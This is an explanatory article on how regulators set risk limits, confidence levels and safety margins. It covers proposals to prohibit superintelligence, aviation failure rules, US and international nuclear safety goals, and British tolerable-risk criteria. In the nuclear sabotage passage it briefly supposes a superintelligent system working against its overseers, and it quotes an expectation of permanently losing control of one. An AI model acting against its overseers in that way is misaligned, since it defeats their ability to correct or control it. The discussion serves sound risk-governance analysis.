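# Confidence thresholds and safety margins for approving decisions with irreversible catastrophic risk

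## What it means to set a threshold for approving a risk

Regulators must approve many dangerous activities before they start, such as running a reactor, flying a new type of aircraft or filling a dam. To decide, a regulator needs an approval rule, which sets what an applicant must show, and with how much confidence, before the activity may go ahead. The regulator typically compares an estimate of the risk with a limit, adds a margin for error, and assesses the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. These rules apply mostly to things that someone can ground, drain or switch off if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, might be impossible for anyone to switch off after a mistake, and since 2025 people have argued publicly about what anyone should have to show before building it.

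The best-known proposal for that case is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* dates the release to 22 October 2025 and counts almost 65,000 signatures that month. The full text, reprinted in Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is one sentence long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it, neither of them numerical: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense.

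So signatories can agree on the sentence and still disagree about what it would permit. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, a blogger who signed, wants the risk of everyone dying to be "very low. Not zero". Very low could mean 1% or one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die), and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. A scientific consensus would not settle this disagreement by itself. Researchers might all put the chance of disaster at 1% and still disagree about whether 1% is safe, because that depends on how much risk people should accept as well as on the machine.

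Later proposals also leave the threshold unspecified. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill proposed by Sanders and Casar in September 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would then need the agency's final approval before releasing a system to the public. The agency would replace the scientific consensus as judge, but the bill's summary sets no numerical limit for it to apply. The bill's target is also broader than the Statement's, and includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

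In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, asks for licences that require companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. Read literally, a guarantee sets the risk threshold at zero and requires complete certainty that the system meets it, which no amount of testing can provide. thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that any workable rule will have to allow an acceptable level of risk.

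### What a number would have to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk limit is then the highest probability, or yearly frequency, that an approval rule permits for a particular harm, and the limit has no meaning unless the rule states that harm.

A 1% limit on the risk from AI would mean something different when set against each of three estimates reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really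 badly", which is vaguer than extinction and probably includes milder outcomes. Only Hubinger's estimate specifies a period.

A limit also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues give a sample limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The baseline in this example is a world without the system, and that world may already be dangerous.

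A threshold also has to specify what it applies to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition, normally one that destroys the aircraft and kills several people, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it doesn't mean one fatal accident per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and that engineers assume there are about 100 different failure conditions that could each cause one. Dividing the allowance among them gives one in a billion for each.

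The FAA also defines the same phrase to mean that the failure is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Whether the two meanings agree depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour then has about a 9% chance of ever occurring. With 5,000 aircraft the chance is about 36%, which makes "not expected" harder to justify, even though each aircraft is as safe as before. If all 100 conditions are at their limits, about nine accidents would be expected in the smaller fleet. Anyone setting a threshold for AI would also have to choose whether it applies to one model, to every copy of it, or to all the models that all companies release, because a limit that looks tiny for one model could add up to a large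 risk across an industry.

Someone also has to choose the limit and decide whether the evidence meets it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to choose the limit. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, which is a reason for someone other than the applicant to judge the evidence as well. Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments and companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

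### Limit, margin and confidence

An approval rule takes this form: *the evidence supports, with confidence C, that the chance of harm H is at most L.* L is the risk limit, and C is the confidence level, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the risk is within that limit. For example, if we are 95% confident that an aircraft's chance of crashing is at most one in a million, then one in a million is the limit on the aircraft's risk, and 95% is the strength of our evidence that the aircraft meets it.

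Unlike a limit, a safety goal is a level to aim for, and an activity that misses it is not automatically forbidden. For example, a nuclear regulator might set a goal for core damage frequency (the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the core) and let a plant that misses it keep running while the owner makes improvements.

The third element, after L and C, is the safety margin, the difference between what a thing can bear and what its designers expect it to bear. People also use the term loosely for any reserve against error, such as requiring an estimated risk to be at most a tenth of the limit. A generous margin helps keep the chance of failure under L but does not determine that chance, as the bridge example below shows.

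Say the heaviest load on a small bridge is 100 tonnes, and bridges built to its design can bear 200 tonnes on average. The margin is 100 tonnes and the safety factor, the ratio of the two loads, is 2. How safe that is depends on how much strength varies from one bridge to the next. If strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, the load sits five standard deviations below the average, and only about one bridge in 3.5 million is too weak. With the same margin but a standard deviation of 60 tonnes, about one in 21 is too weak.

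Suppose the 20-tonne figure comes from six test pieces. The engineer reports a failure chance of one in 3.5 million, which would satisfy a very strict limit, but six tests give little confidence in that estimate. If the true standard deviation is 40 tonnes, the chance of failure is about one in 160, and six tests would still show a spread of 20 tonnes or less about 6% of the time. An engineer can also have strong evidence that a design meets a limit that is too loose. A few hundred tests on the 60-tonne design could make an engineer 99% sure that the chance of failure is below one in ten, but that limit is far too loose for a bridge people will cross.

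In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the aviation rule *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964) states probability and confidence separately. Where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity, designers must choose strength values that the material will meet with 99% probability and 95% confidence. The simplest way is to test randomly chosen specimens and use the strength of the weakest one. With n specimens, the chance that at least 99% of the material is stronger than the weakest specimen is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 specimens. For redundant structures, where the load of a broken element passes safely to its neighbours, the required probability falls to 90% while the confidence stays at 95%, so 29 specimens are enough.

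The one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft systems is far stricter about L, but the FAA's guidance attaches no confidence percentage to it. The FAA even accepts a result up to three times the figure as being "on the order of" one in a billion. To compensate, it requires that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophe and that applicants justify their assumptions and data. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency adds that the figures are aids to engineering judgement, not goals for the accident rate, so approval ultimately depends on that judgement.

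Written in this form, the Statement on Superintelligence is an approval rule that lacks L. "Broad scientific consensus" serves as C, although it measures confidence by counting experts rather than tests. "Safely and controllably" loosely indicates H.

### Yearly rates and single acts

Limits for reactors are usually set as a yearly accident frequency, but the risk accumulates over time and across plants. If a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and the years are independent, its chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% over a century. A hundred such plants have about the same 1% chance in a single year, and about a 63% chance of at least one accident over a century.

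A single irreversible act has one probability of disaster rather than a yearly rate. If launching a system carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, that is the total risk, however much time passes. The nuclear industry's "one in 10,000" is a risk per year, and applying the number to a single act drops that unit. Over a plant's working life, the nuclear figure permits many times more risk than the same number would for a single act.

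One deployment could also create some chance of disaster in every following year, so a limit on the risk from approving it has to cover all those years combined. The total depends on whether the yearly chance shrinks. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all time is about 2%. If it stays at 1%, the total passes 63% within a century and keeps climbing towards certainty.

Under a yearly limit, the regulator can also revise its estimates as near misses occur, and can close a plant that looks worse than expected long before the century is out. The probability of a one-time event can't be checked against such a record, so it can only express how strongly someone expects the event, given a model and the available evidence.

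In the sense that matters for superintelligence, a failure is irreversible when it also removes the ability to correct it. A fatal plane crash is irreversible for the people it kills, but afterwards investigators find the cause, the regulator grounds the type, and engineers change the part. Human extinction would be irreversible in the stricter sense, and so would a permanent loss of control over the system, even if people survived it. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, on what will happen if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, meaning better methods of making AI act as its developers intend: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

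### Two ways to be wrong

An approval rule can fail by approving something unsafe or by rejecting something safe. Changing L or C mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. Suppose 110 designs come up for review, of which 100 are safe and ten are unsafe. A reviewer who approves 95% of the safe designs and 10% of the unsafe ones rejects five safe designs and approves one unsafe one. A stricter reviewer who approves 60% of the safe designs and 1% of the unsafe ones approves an unsafe design in only about one such batch in ten, but rejects 40 safe designs in every batch. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which a stricter standard applied to the same evidence cannot do.

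Wrong approvals and wrong refusals harm different people. When a regulator wrongly approves an aircraft, the passengers are harmed first, and the manufacturer suffers some losses later. When it wrongly refuses a drug, the company loses its investment and patients lose a treatment that would have helped them recover, though most never learn of it. Wrongly approving superintelligence could harm everyone alive, including people in countries with no say in the decision. Wrongly refusing it would also harm many people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Statement's first signatories, says in Hardin's announcement that frontier AI could unlock solutions to major global challenges. A refusal would leave people suffering from those problems for longer.

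Critics of the Statement worry mainly about wrong refusals. In an exchange with the signatories reported by thezvi, AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. He also thought that a global body strong enough to enforce the ban would itself be dangerous. A commenter on the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had met both of the Statement's conditions. If none has, the rule would block safe machines as well as unsafe ones.

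The two errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them, which strongly affects how strict the rule should be. After a wrong refusal, the machine remains unbuilt and a later review can still approve it, though the losses from delay grow with the wait. The Statement allows that later review. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's ban on superintelligence as permanent, so only a new law could reopen the question.

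## How nuclear regulators set limits on reactor accidents

For about two decades, American regulators licensed nuclear reactors without calculating how likely a serious accident was. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to decide what that meant. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces what followed in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to oversee US reactors. Early engineers had too little operating experience to estimate accident probabilities, so they imagined a set of bad accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one, and checked that the plant would still protect the public. They also relied on defence in depth, which means layering protections so that people outside the plant stay safe if one fails,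 but they did not calculate how much risk remained.

### The first proposed numbers

In 1967, F.R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging a reactor by the frequency and size of its possible accidents, and accepting larger accidents only if they were rarer. He measured an accident's size by its release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that escapes from damaged fuel.

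American proposals soon settled on a probability of one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but disagreed about which accidents it covered. In 1973 regulatory staff applied it to any accident that exposed people to more radiation than the rules on reactor sites allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert body that advises the NRC, applied it to accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The 1976 proposal was looser, because an accident could exceed the radiation limits and still do much less harm than such a crash.

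There was no established method for checking whether a plant met such a figure until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) supplied one. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the president's commission on the accident told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it expected reactors to be.

### How a risk assessment produces an estimate

The study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with events that could disturb a reactor, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. Analysts trace what happens if each protection works or fails. For each path, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the chance of each failure along the way. The core damage frequency is the sum of the results for all paths that end in a damaged core.

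Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three machines fail together in one of every 25,000 power cuts, so this sequence damages the core once in 500,000 years. Now suppose that one power cut in 200 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The core is then damaged about once in 37,000 years, more than 13 times as often. An assessment that leaves out the flood would miss this increase, even if its data on how reliable each generator is in ordinary conditions were accurate.

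*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), an overview of international practice, describes three successive levels of assessment. Level 1 estimates the likelihood of core damage. Level 2 adds the chance that radioactive material escapes from the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Level 3, which is less common, estimates the harm to people and the environment. Each level needs further assumptions, so an estimate of deaths is usually less certain than an estimate of core damage.

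### Where one in 10,000 came from

In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a trial set of safety goals. For each risk it proposed an upper limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. The goal for a large-scale fuel melt was a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. For cancer deaths, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee set the nuclear limit at 10 deaths for the same output and the goal at fewer than two.

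The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, also proposed one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage. It had presented its ideas to an ACRS subcommittee that July. At that rate, it reasoned, the expected fleet of reactors would have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island about once in several decades. A fleet of 250, for example, would have one every 40 years on average. The Forum argued that this would spare people near the plants from frightening events and limit economic losses. Chauncy Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, thought that protecting the owners' investment might often require more safety than protecting the public would.

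These arguments concern how often an industry can accept losing a reactor, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. They also depend on the number of reactors, which is now about 440 worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly one in 10,000 a year, we would expect an accident about every 23 years, and the chance of at least one in any decade would be about 36%. At one in 100,000, the average interval would be about 227 years.

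### The health objectives

The NRC's commissioners issued their final policy statement in August 1986, after a 1982 draft and a two-year trial. It sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks society faces.

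Two numerical objectives define "significant". For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The trial version averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles, which would have lowered the average by including people likely to receive very little radiation.

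According to Gordon and colleagues, regulators usually convert these percentages to annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. These figures imply that the background annual risk of death is about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer. For 100,000 people living within ten miles of a plant, the cancer objective allows 0.2 expected deaths a year, in addition to about 200 cancer deaths from other causes.

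The 0.1% figure is a judgement, and its derivation does not rule out 0.3% or 0.05%. The commissioners considered 0.1% low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry, and acknowledged that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

Both objectives also concern an average individual, so they don't become stricter as an accident threatens more people. Taken alone, the objective for prompt death would permit a one in two million yearly chance of an accident that killed everyone on Earth, because each person's risk would still be within the limit. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (1997), L. Joseph Callan, then the NRC's senior staff official, made the related point that the second goal is about society, but the staff were measuring it by the risk to an individual.

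### From deaths back to core damage

The 1986 statement left out the trial version's one in 10,000 figure for core melts. Regulators later brought it back as a working benchmark because engineers can estimate core damage more reliably than deaths. The ACRS recommended it again in 1987, and the commissioners approved it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

In 1997 the staff added a figure of one in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate. They used existing risk assessments to choose a level that would ensure plants met the objective for prompt death. That objective is 5 in 10 million a year, so the two figures match if an average person within a mile has a 5% chance of dying in such a release.

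An earlier attempt to limit the frequency of large releases failed. In 1986 the commissioners suggested a maximum of one in a million a year for any "large release", but didn't define the term. The staff later proposed to count any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. If 1,000 people live within a mile and such a release kills one of them, a frequency of one in a million a year gives each person an average risk of one in a billion a year, 500 times below the health objective. The staff concluded that any workable definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives it was meant to represent, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop trying to define the term.

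The core damage benchmark is also stricter than the health objectives. Callan pointed out that some plants that meet the health objectives would fail it. For instance, a plant with a strong containment could have core damage fairly often but cause almost no deaths.

### What the US figures do not promise

In US practice, all of these figures are safety goals. The NRC's commissioners told staff to state explicitly that the goals were not limits, and Travers (2001) drafted a revised policy for them in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The commissioners declined to issue the revision, and NRC staff were still working with the 1986 text in 2025.

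The figures influence decisions. Under the 1997 guidelines, NRC staff expect the operator of a plant with a core damage frequency above one in 10,000 to propose only changes that lower the figure or leave it unchanged. They also use the benchmark to decide which new safety requirements deserve a full comparison of costs and benefits. But the legal test for a licence is still adequate protection, which the NRC normally presumes a plant provides if it complies with the regulations. In 1990 the commissioners explained that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

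NRC staff compare the goals with the mean estimate, an average of the possible values weighted by how likely each is. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 2,000. The mean is about one in 17,000, so the plant meets the benchmark despite a 10% chance that its true frequency is five times the benchmark. The mean takes some account of uncertainty, since the worse possibility accounts for most of it here, but it doesn't fix a confidence level. In 1986 the commissioners wanted staff to estimate how much confidence their results deserved, but Callan reported 11 years later that staff had not attached any numerical confidence level when they used the goals.

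The commissioners excluded sabotage from the estimates because they saw no basis for measuring its risk, and said they intended to keep that risk very low by other means. Assessors can count how often pumps fail, but a saboteur chooses when to act and may disable a pump and its backup together. This gap would also matter for superintelligence, because a system working against its overseers would behave more like a saboteur than a faulty pump.

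The goals also leave out contaminated land. Callan noted that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown how much harm contamination could do to a society. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that contamination and long-term relocation after the 2011 Fukushima accident did far more damage than the health effects of radiation. The NRC's staff and advisers considered a wider policy after Fukushima, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to improve the guidance on counting economic losses.

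### Why regulators want several layers

In 1980, the ACRS doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that fuel melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 a year, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made the calculation too complex. So it asked for a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, rather than relying on one very small number. The NRC later used one in ten for the chance that the containment fails after core damage. Multiplying one in 10,000 a year by one in ten gives one in 100,000 a year, and engineers can examine each part with different evidence.

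The one in ten is a conditional probability, so it has to account for events, such as a violent earthquake, that damage both the reactor and the containment. If engineers estimate it from containment failures in milder accidents, the product will be too low.

Defence in depth also protects against accident causes that nobody included in the risk calculation. A containment can hold back radioactive material whether the core melted because of a known pump fault or an unforeseen one. The NRC's approach also includes siting plants away from large populations and planning for evacuation, which reduce the harm if the containment fails too. Callan worried that making the core damage figure a full safety goal, without a matching goal for containment, would weaken the balance between prevention and containment. A plant that was good at preventing core damage could then have a poor containment and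 still meet every goal.

### How other countries set the figures

Gordon and colleagues drew on a survey of more than 20 national organisations for the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table gives some of the frequencies per reactor per year.

| Country | Core damage | Large or early release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Goal of 1 in 10,000 | Goal of 1 in 100,000 |
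| Japan | Goal of 1 in 10,000 | Goal of 1 in 1 million |
| Hungary | Limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Limit of 1 in 100,000 for existing reactors, 1 in 1 million for new ones |
| Switzerland | Limit of 1 in 10,000 and goal of 1 in 100,000 for existing reactors | Goal of 1 in 1 million for existing reactors |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000: a goal for existing reactors, a limit for new ones | 1 in 2 million: a goal for existing reactors, a limit for new ones |
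| Netherlands | Limit of 1 in 1 million | "Practical elimination" for new reactors |
| India | Limit of 1 in 1 million | Limit of 1 in 10 million for faults inside the plant at full power |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | No figure from the regulator | No figure from the regulator |

Many countries have converged on a probability of about one in 100,000 for core damage and one in a million for a large release, ten times stricter than the US goals. The NRC has considered adopting these figures. In 1990 its commissioners praised manufacturers for designing new reactors to one in 100,000 but refused to make that the official figure. The NRC has since reaffirmed that its existing goals are sufficient for new plants.

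We can't tell from the table which country has the safest reactors, because countries define a large release differently and their limits cover different causes. Japan counts a release as large if it contains 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance, while Hungary defines a large release in words. France has a core damage limit of one in 100,000 for new reactors, which includes natural hazards but not malicious acts. It also has a goal of one in a million, which covers only faults inside the plant. A new French reactor in an earthquake zone could meet the one-in-a-million goal and still exceed the limit.

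Sweden's regulator sets no official figure but requires operators to choose and justify their own criteria, and for core damage they use between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The United Kingdom sets its figures for the risk of death. New facilities should keep the yearly risk to a person off the site below one in 10,000, and the regulator generally stops pressing for improvements once the risk is below one in a million. The UK and the Netherlands also have criteria for accidents that kill many people.

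Most countries apply the figures to one reactor at a time. The Fukushima accident involved several reactors on one site, and regulators are now asking how to set goals for a whole site. If each of six reactors on a site has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the expected number of damaged cores is six in 10,000 a year. A single tsunami might also damage several cores at once.

A stricter target may also affect how utilities calculate their risk. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese utilities estimate core damage frequencies between one in a million and one in 100,000. A target of one in 10,000 would therefore give them no reason to improve. But the authors fear that a target of one in a million would tempt utilities to adjust their assumptions until they met it, particularly since Japan's regulator comments on the assessments without rigorously checking them. They propose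 that each utility set a target below its own latest estimate and commit to physical improvements to reach it. This would require even safe plants to keep improving, though a utility could make its target easier by starting with a high estimate.

### Practical elimination

For the worst releases, some regulators require "practical elimination" instead of setting a frequency limit. Nuclear engineers generally use the term to mean that designers must show the accident is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. For example, if no pipe opens into a fuel-storage pool below the top of the fuel, a broken pipe can't drain enough water to uncover the fuel, no matter how often pipes break.

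France and the Netherlands apply the requirement to large early releases from new reactors. France also applies it to fuel damage in storage pools at all reactors. Finland applies it to early releases that would force authorities to protect the population, and also keeps its limit of one in two million for large releases. Czech operators have adopted it as a goal for new plants.

Practical elimination emphasizes C, the confidence in the evidence, and states L only in words. It works best where designers can remove the cause of an accident, as with the pool. Where they can only make the accident less likely, someone still has to decide what "extremely unlikely" means, and the earlier questions about the estimate still apply. A claim of physical impossibility can also be wrong if the designers have missed another way for the accident to happen.

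### The American rule of 2026

In 2026, the US adopted new licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. The commissioners affirmed Part 53 on 25 March (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Companies may use either Part 53 or the older rules.

NRC staff originally wanted to make the two health objectives binding under Part 53, but the commissioners refused. In comments on the draft, published by the NRC, one commissioner deleted the figures on the grounds that the goals were for judging regulations in general, not individual plants. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, gave another reason in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*. It said the health effects are too small to measure while a plant is running,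 so no operator could demonstrate compliance by measuring them. In the earlier example, the 0.2 expected deaths among 100,000 people would be undetectable among 200 other deaths. An operator could still calculate the risk from a model, but the rule would then depend on the model.

Under the final Part 53 rule, applicants propose their own overall measure of risk and the level they intend to meet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), written while the rule was still a proposal, called such a licensing requirement a departure because the NRC had previously used risk measures only to inform its decisions. K&L Gates describes probabilistic risk assessment as largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how a plant plans for emergencies.

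The new rules also drop the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one of its components fails. The NRC argues that risk assessment, defence in depth and monitoring the plant's performance together make the criterion unnecessary. Aviation regulators have kept their comparable rule alongside the one-in-a-billion figure.

In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute complains that the final rule never defines "safe enough". The rule keeps the health objectives as a reference but doesn't set a single standard for every plant. Applicants can choose a measure that suits an unusual design, and the NRC has to decide case by case whether the chosen level is strict enough. The NRC could therefore license two reactors under the same rule after they met different standards.

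## Tolerable-risk criteria and accidents that kill many people

British regulators also judge nuclear plants case by case, but they do so for risks that fall between two published levels. Above the upper level, they refuse an activity in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever its benefits. Below the lower level, they generally stop asking for improvements. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

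The scheme came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated industrial risks in Britain, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to all the industrial risks that the agency regulated.

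HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect that person to keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

### Where the British figures came from

The 1992 edition gives a reason for each of its main figures, which are yearly risks of death for one person.

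| Level | Yearly risk | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | At least ten times stricter than the limit for workers |
| Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | Proposed by the Hinkley Point inquiry, and broadly achievable |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | Too small to worry people or change their behaviour |

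HSE based the limit for workers on fatality statistics, which showed that only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. It wanted a stricter limit for the public because workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, while people living near a plant have no such choice and may be unusually vulnerable. These reasons support a lower limit but don't explain why it should be ten times lower rather than five or fifty. HSE adds that 1 in 10,000 happens to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, which supports the figure but isn't how HSE chose it.

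HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, which is about a twentieth of the limit, and even in farming and forestry the rate was about one in 13,000. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore comes from ALARP. An operator whose plant is far below the limit can still break the law by leaving out a cheap precaution, whereas a US reactor that meets the health objectives has fully met the goal they define.

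### Gross disproportion

The legal test dates from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Whether the employer can afford the precaution doesn't matter.

For this comparison, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. The figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a life is worth £1 million. Across 100,000 such people, the payments total £1 million and the reduction prevents one expected death.

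Suppose 20 workers at a chemical plant each face a risk of death just under the limit, at 1 in 1,000 a year. A new shutdown valve would halve that risk, cost £1.5 million and last 30 years. It would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year and 0.3 over its life, at £5 million for each death prevented. This is five times the value HSE places on preventing a death. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors, treats the cost as grossly disproportionate at this level of risk only if it is at least ten times the benefit, so the company would have to fit the valve.

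Now suppose the 20 workers face a risk of only 1 in 500,000. Halving it with the same valve would cost £2.5 billion per death prevented, which is clearly disproportionate. A £3,000 alarm that halved the risk would cost £5 million per death prevented, the same as the valve in the dangerous plant. But the guidance suggests a factor of only one or two near the bottom of the tolerable band, so the company could refuse to buy the alarm.

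According to the same guidance, an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the first example, a tenfold error could put the true ratio of cost to benefit anywhere from 0.5 to 50. HSE and the companies it regulated avoided setting an official multiplier, and the courts never defined one, so inspectors had to use judgement.

Critics think this judgement has become too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government appointed, found that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds to costs and delays. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a law firm's commentary, argues that the taskforce's recommendation on this test has important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry, because the same test applies throughout health and safety law.

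### Choosing a tolerable level

HSE set its figure of one in a million largely by comparison with everyday risks. The figure is roughly equal to the chance of being electrocuted at home in a year, and ten times the chance of being killed by lightning. These comparisons make small numbers easier to grasp, but two risks of the same size may not be equally tolerable. People use electricity by choice and benefit from it directly, and HSE acknowledges that they demand much lower risks when others impose them. Small risks also add up. Someone exposed to 100 separate one-in-a-million risks faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

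Another method is to infer what people will tolerate from the risks they already take. Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and concluded that the public would accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. HSE used the same kind of inference for its worker limit, taking the risks in the most dangerous large occupations as a guide to what workers will tolerate.

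But people may never have consented to the risks they bear. A miner may have no other job to go to. Workers who handled asbestos could not have agreed to its dangers, because, as HSE notes, the link between such substances and later deaths may emerge only long afterwards. HSE itself wrote in 1992 that the risk to Britain from existing reactors, including French ones that could contaminate southern England, "exists and is accepted". British residents had no vote on the French reactors. (Whether anyone may impose a grave risk without consent, however small the probability, is a separate moral question.)

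A regulator can instead weigh the cost of safety against the harm it prevents. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig did this for sea dikes in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), three years after a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. He looked for the dike height that minimized the building cost plus the expected cost of all future floods.

For example, suppose the sea overtops a dike once in 1,000 years on average, causing €50 billion of damage. Each extra metre of height costs €100 million and makes a flood ten times less likely. The first metre saves an expected €45 million a year, which is worth €2.25 billion today at an interest rate of 2%. The second is worth €225 million and the third only €22.5 million, less than it costs. So the builders should stop after two metres, when the chance of a flood is 1 in 100,000 a year.

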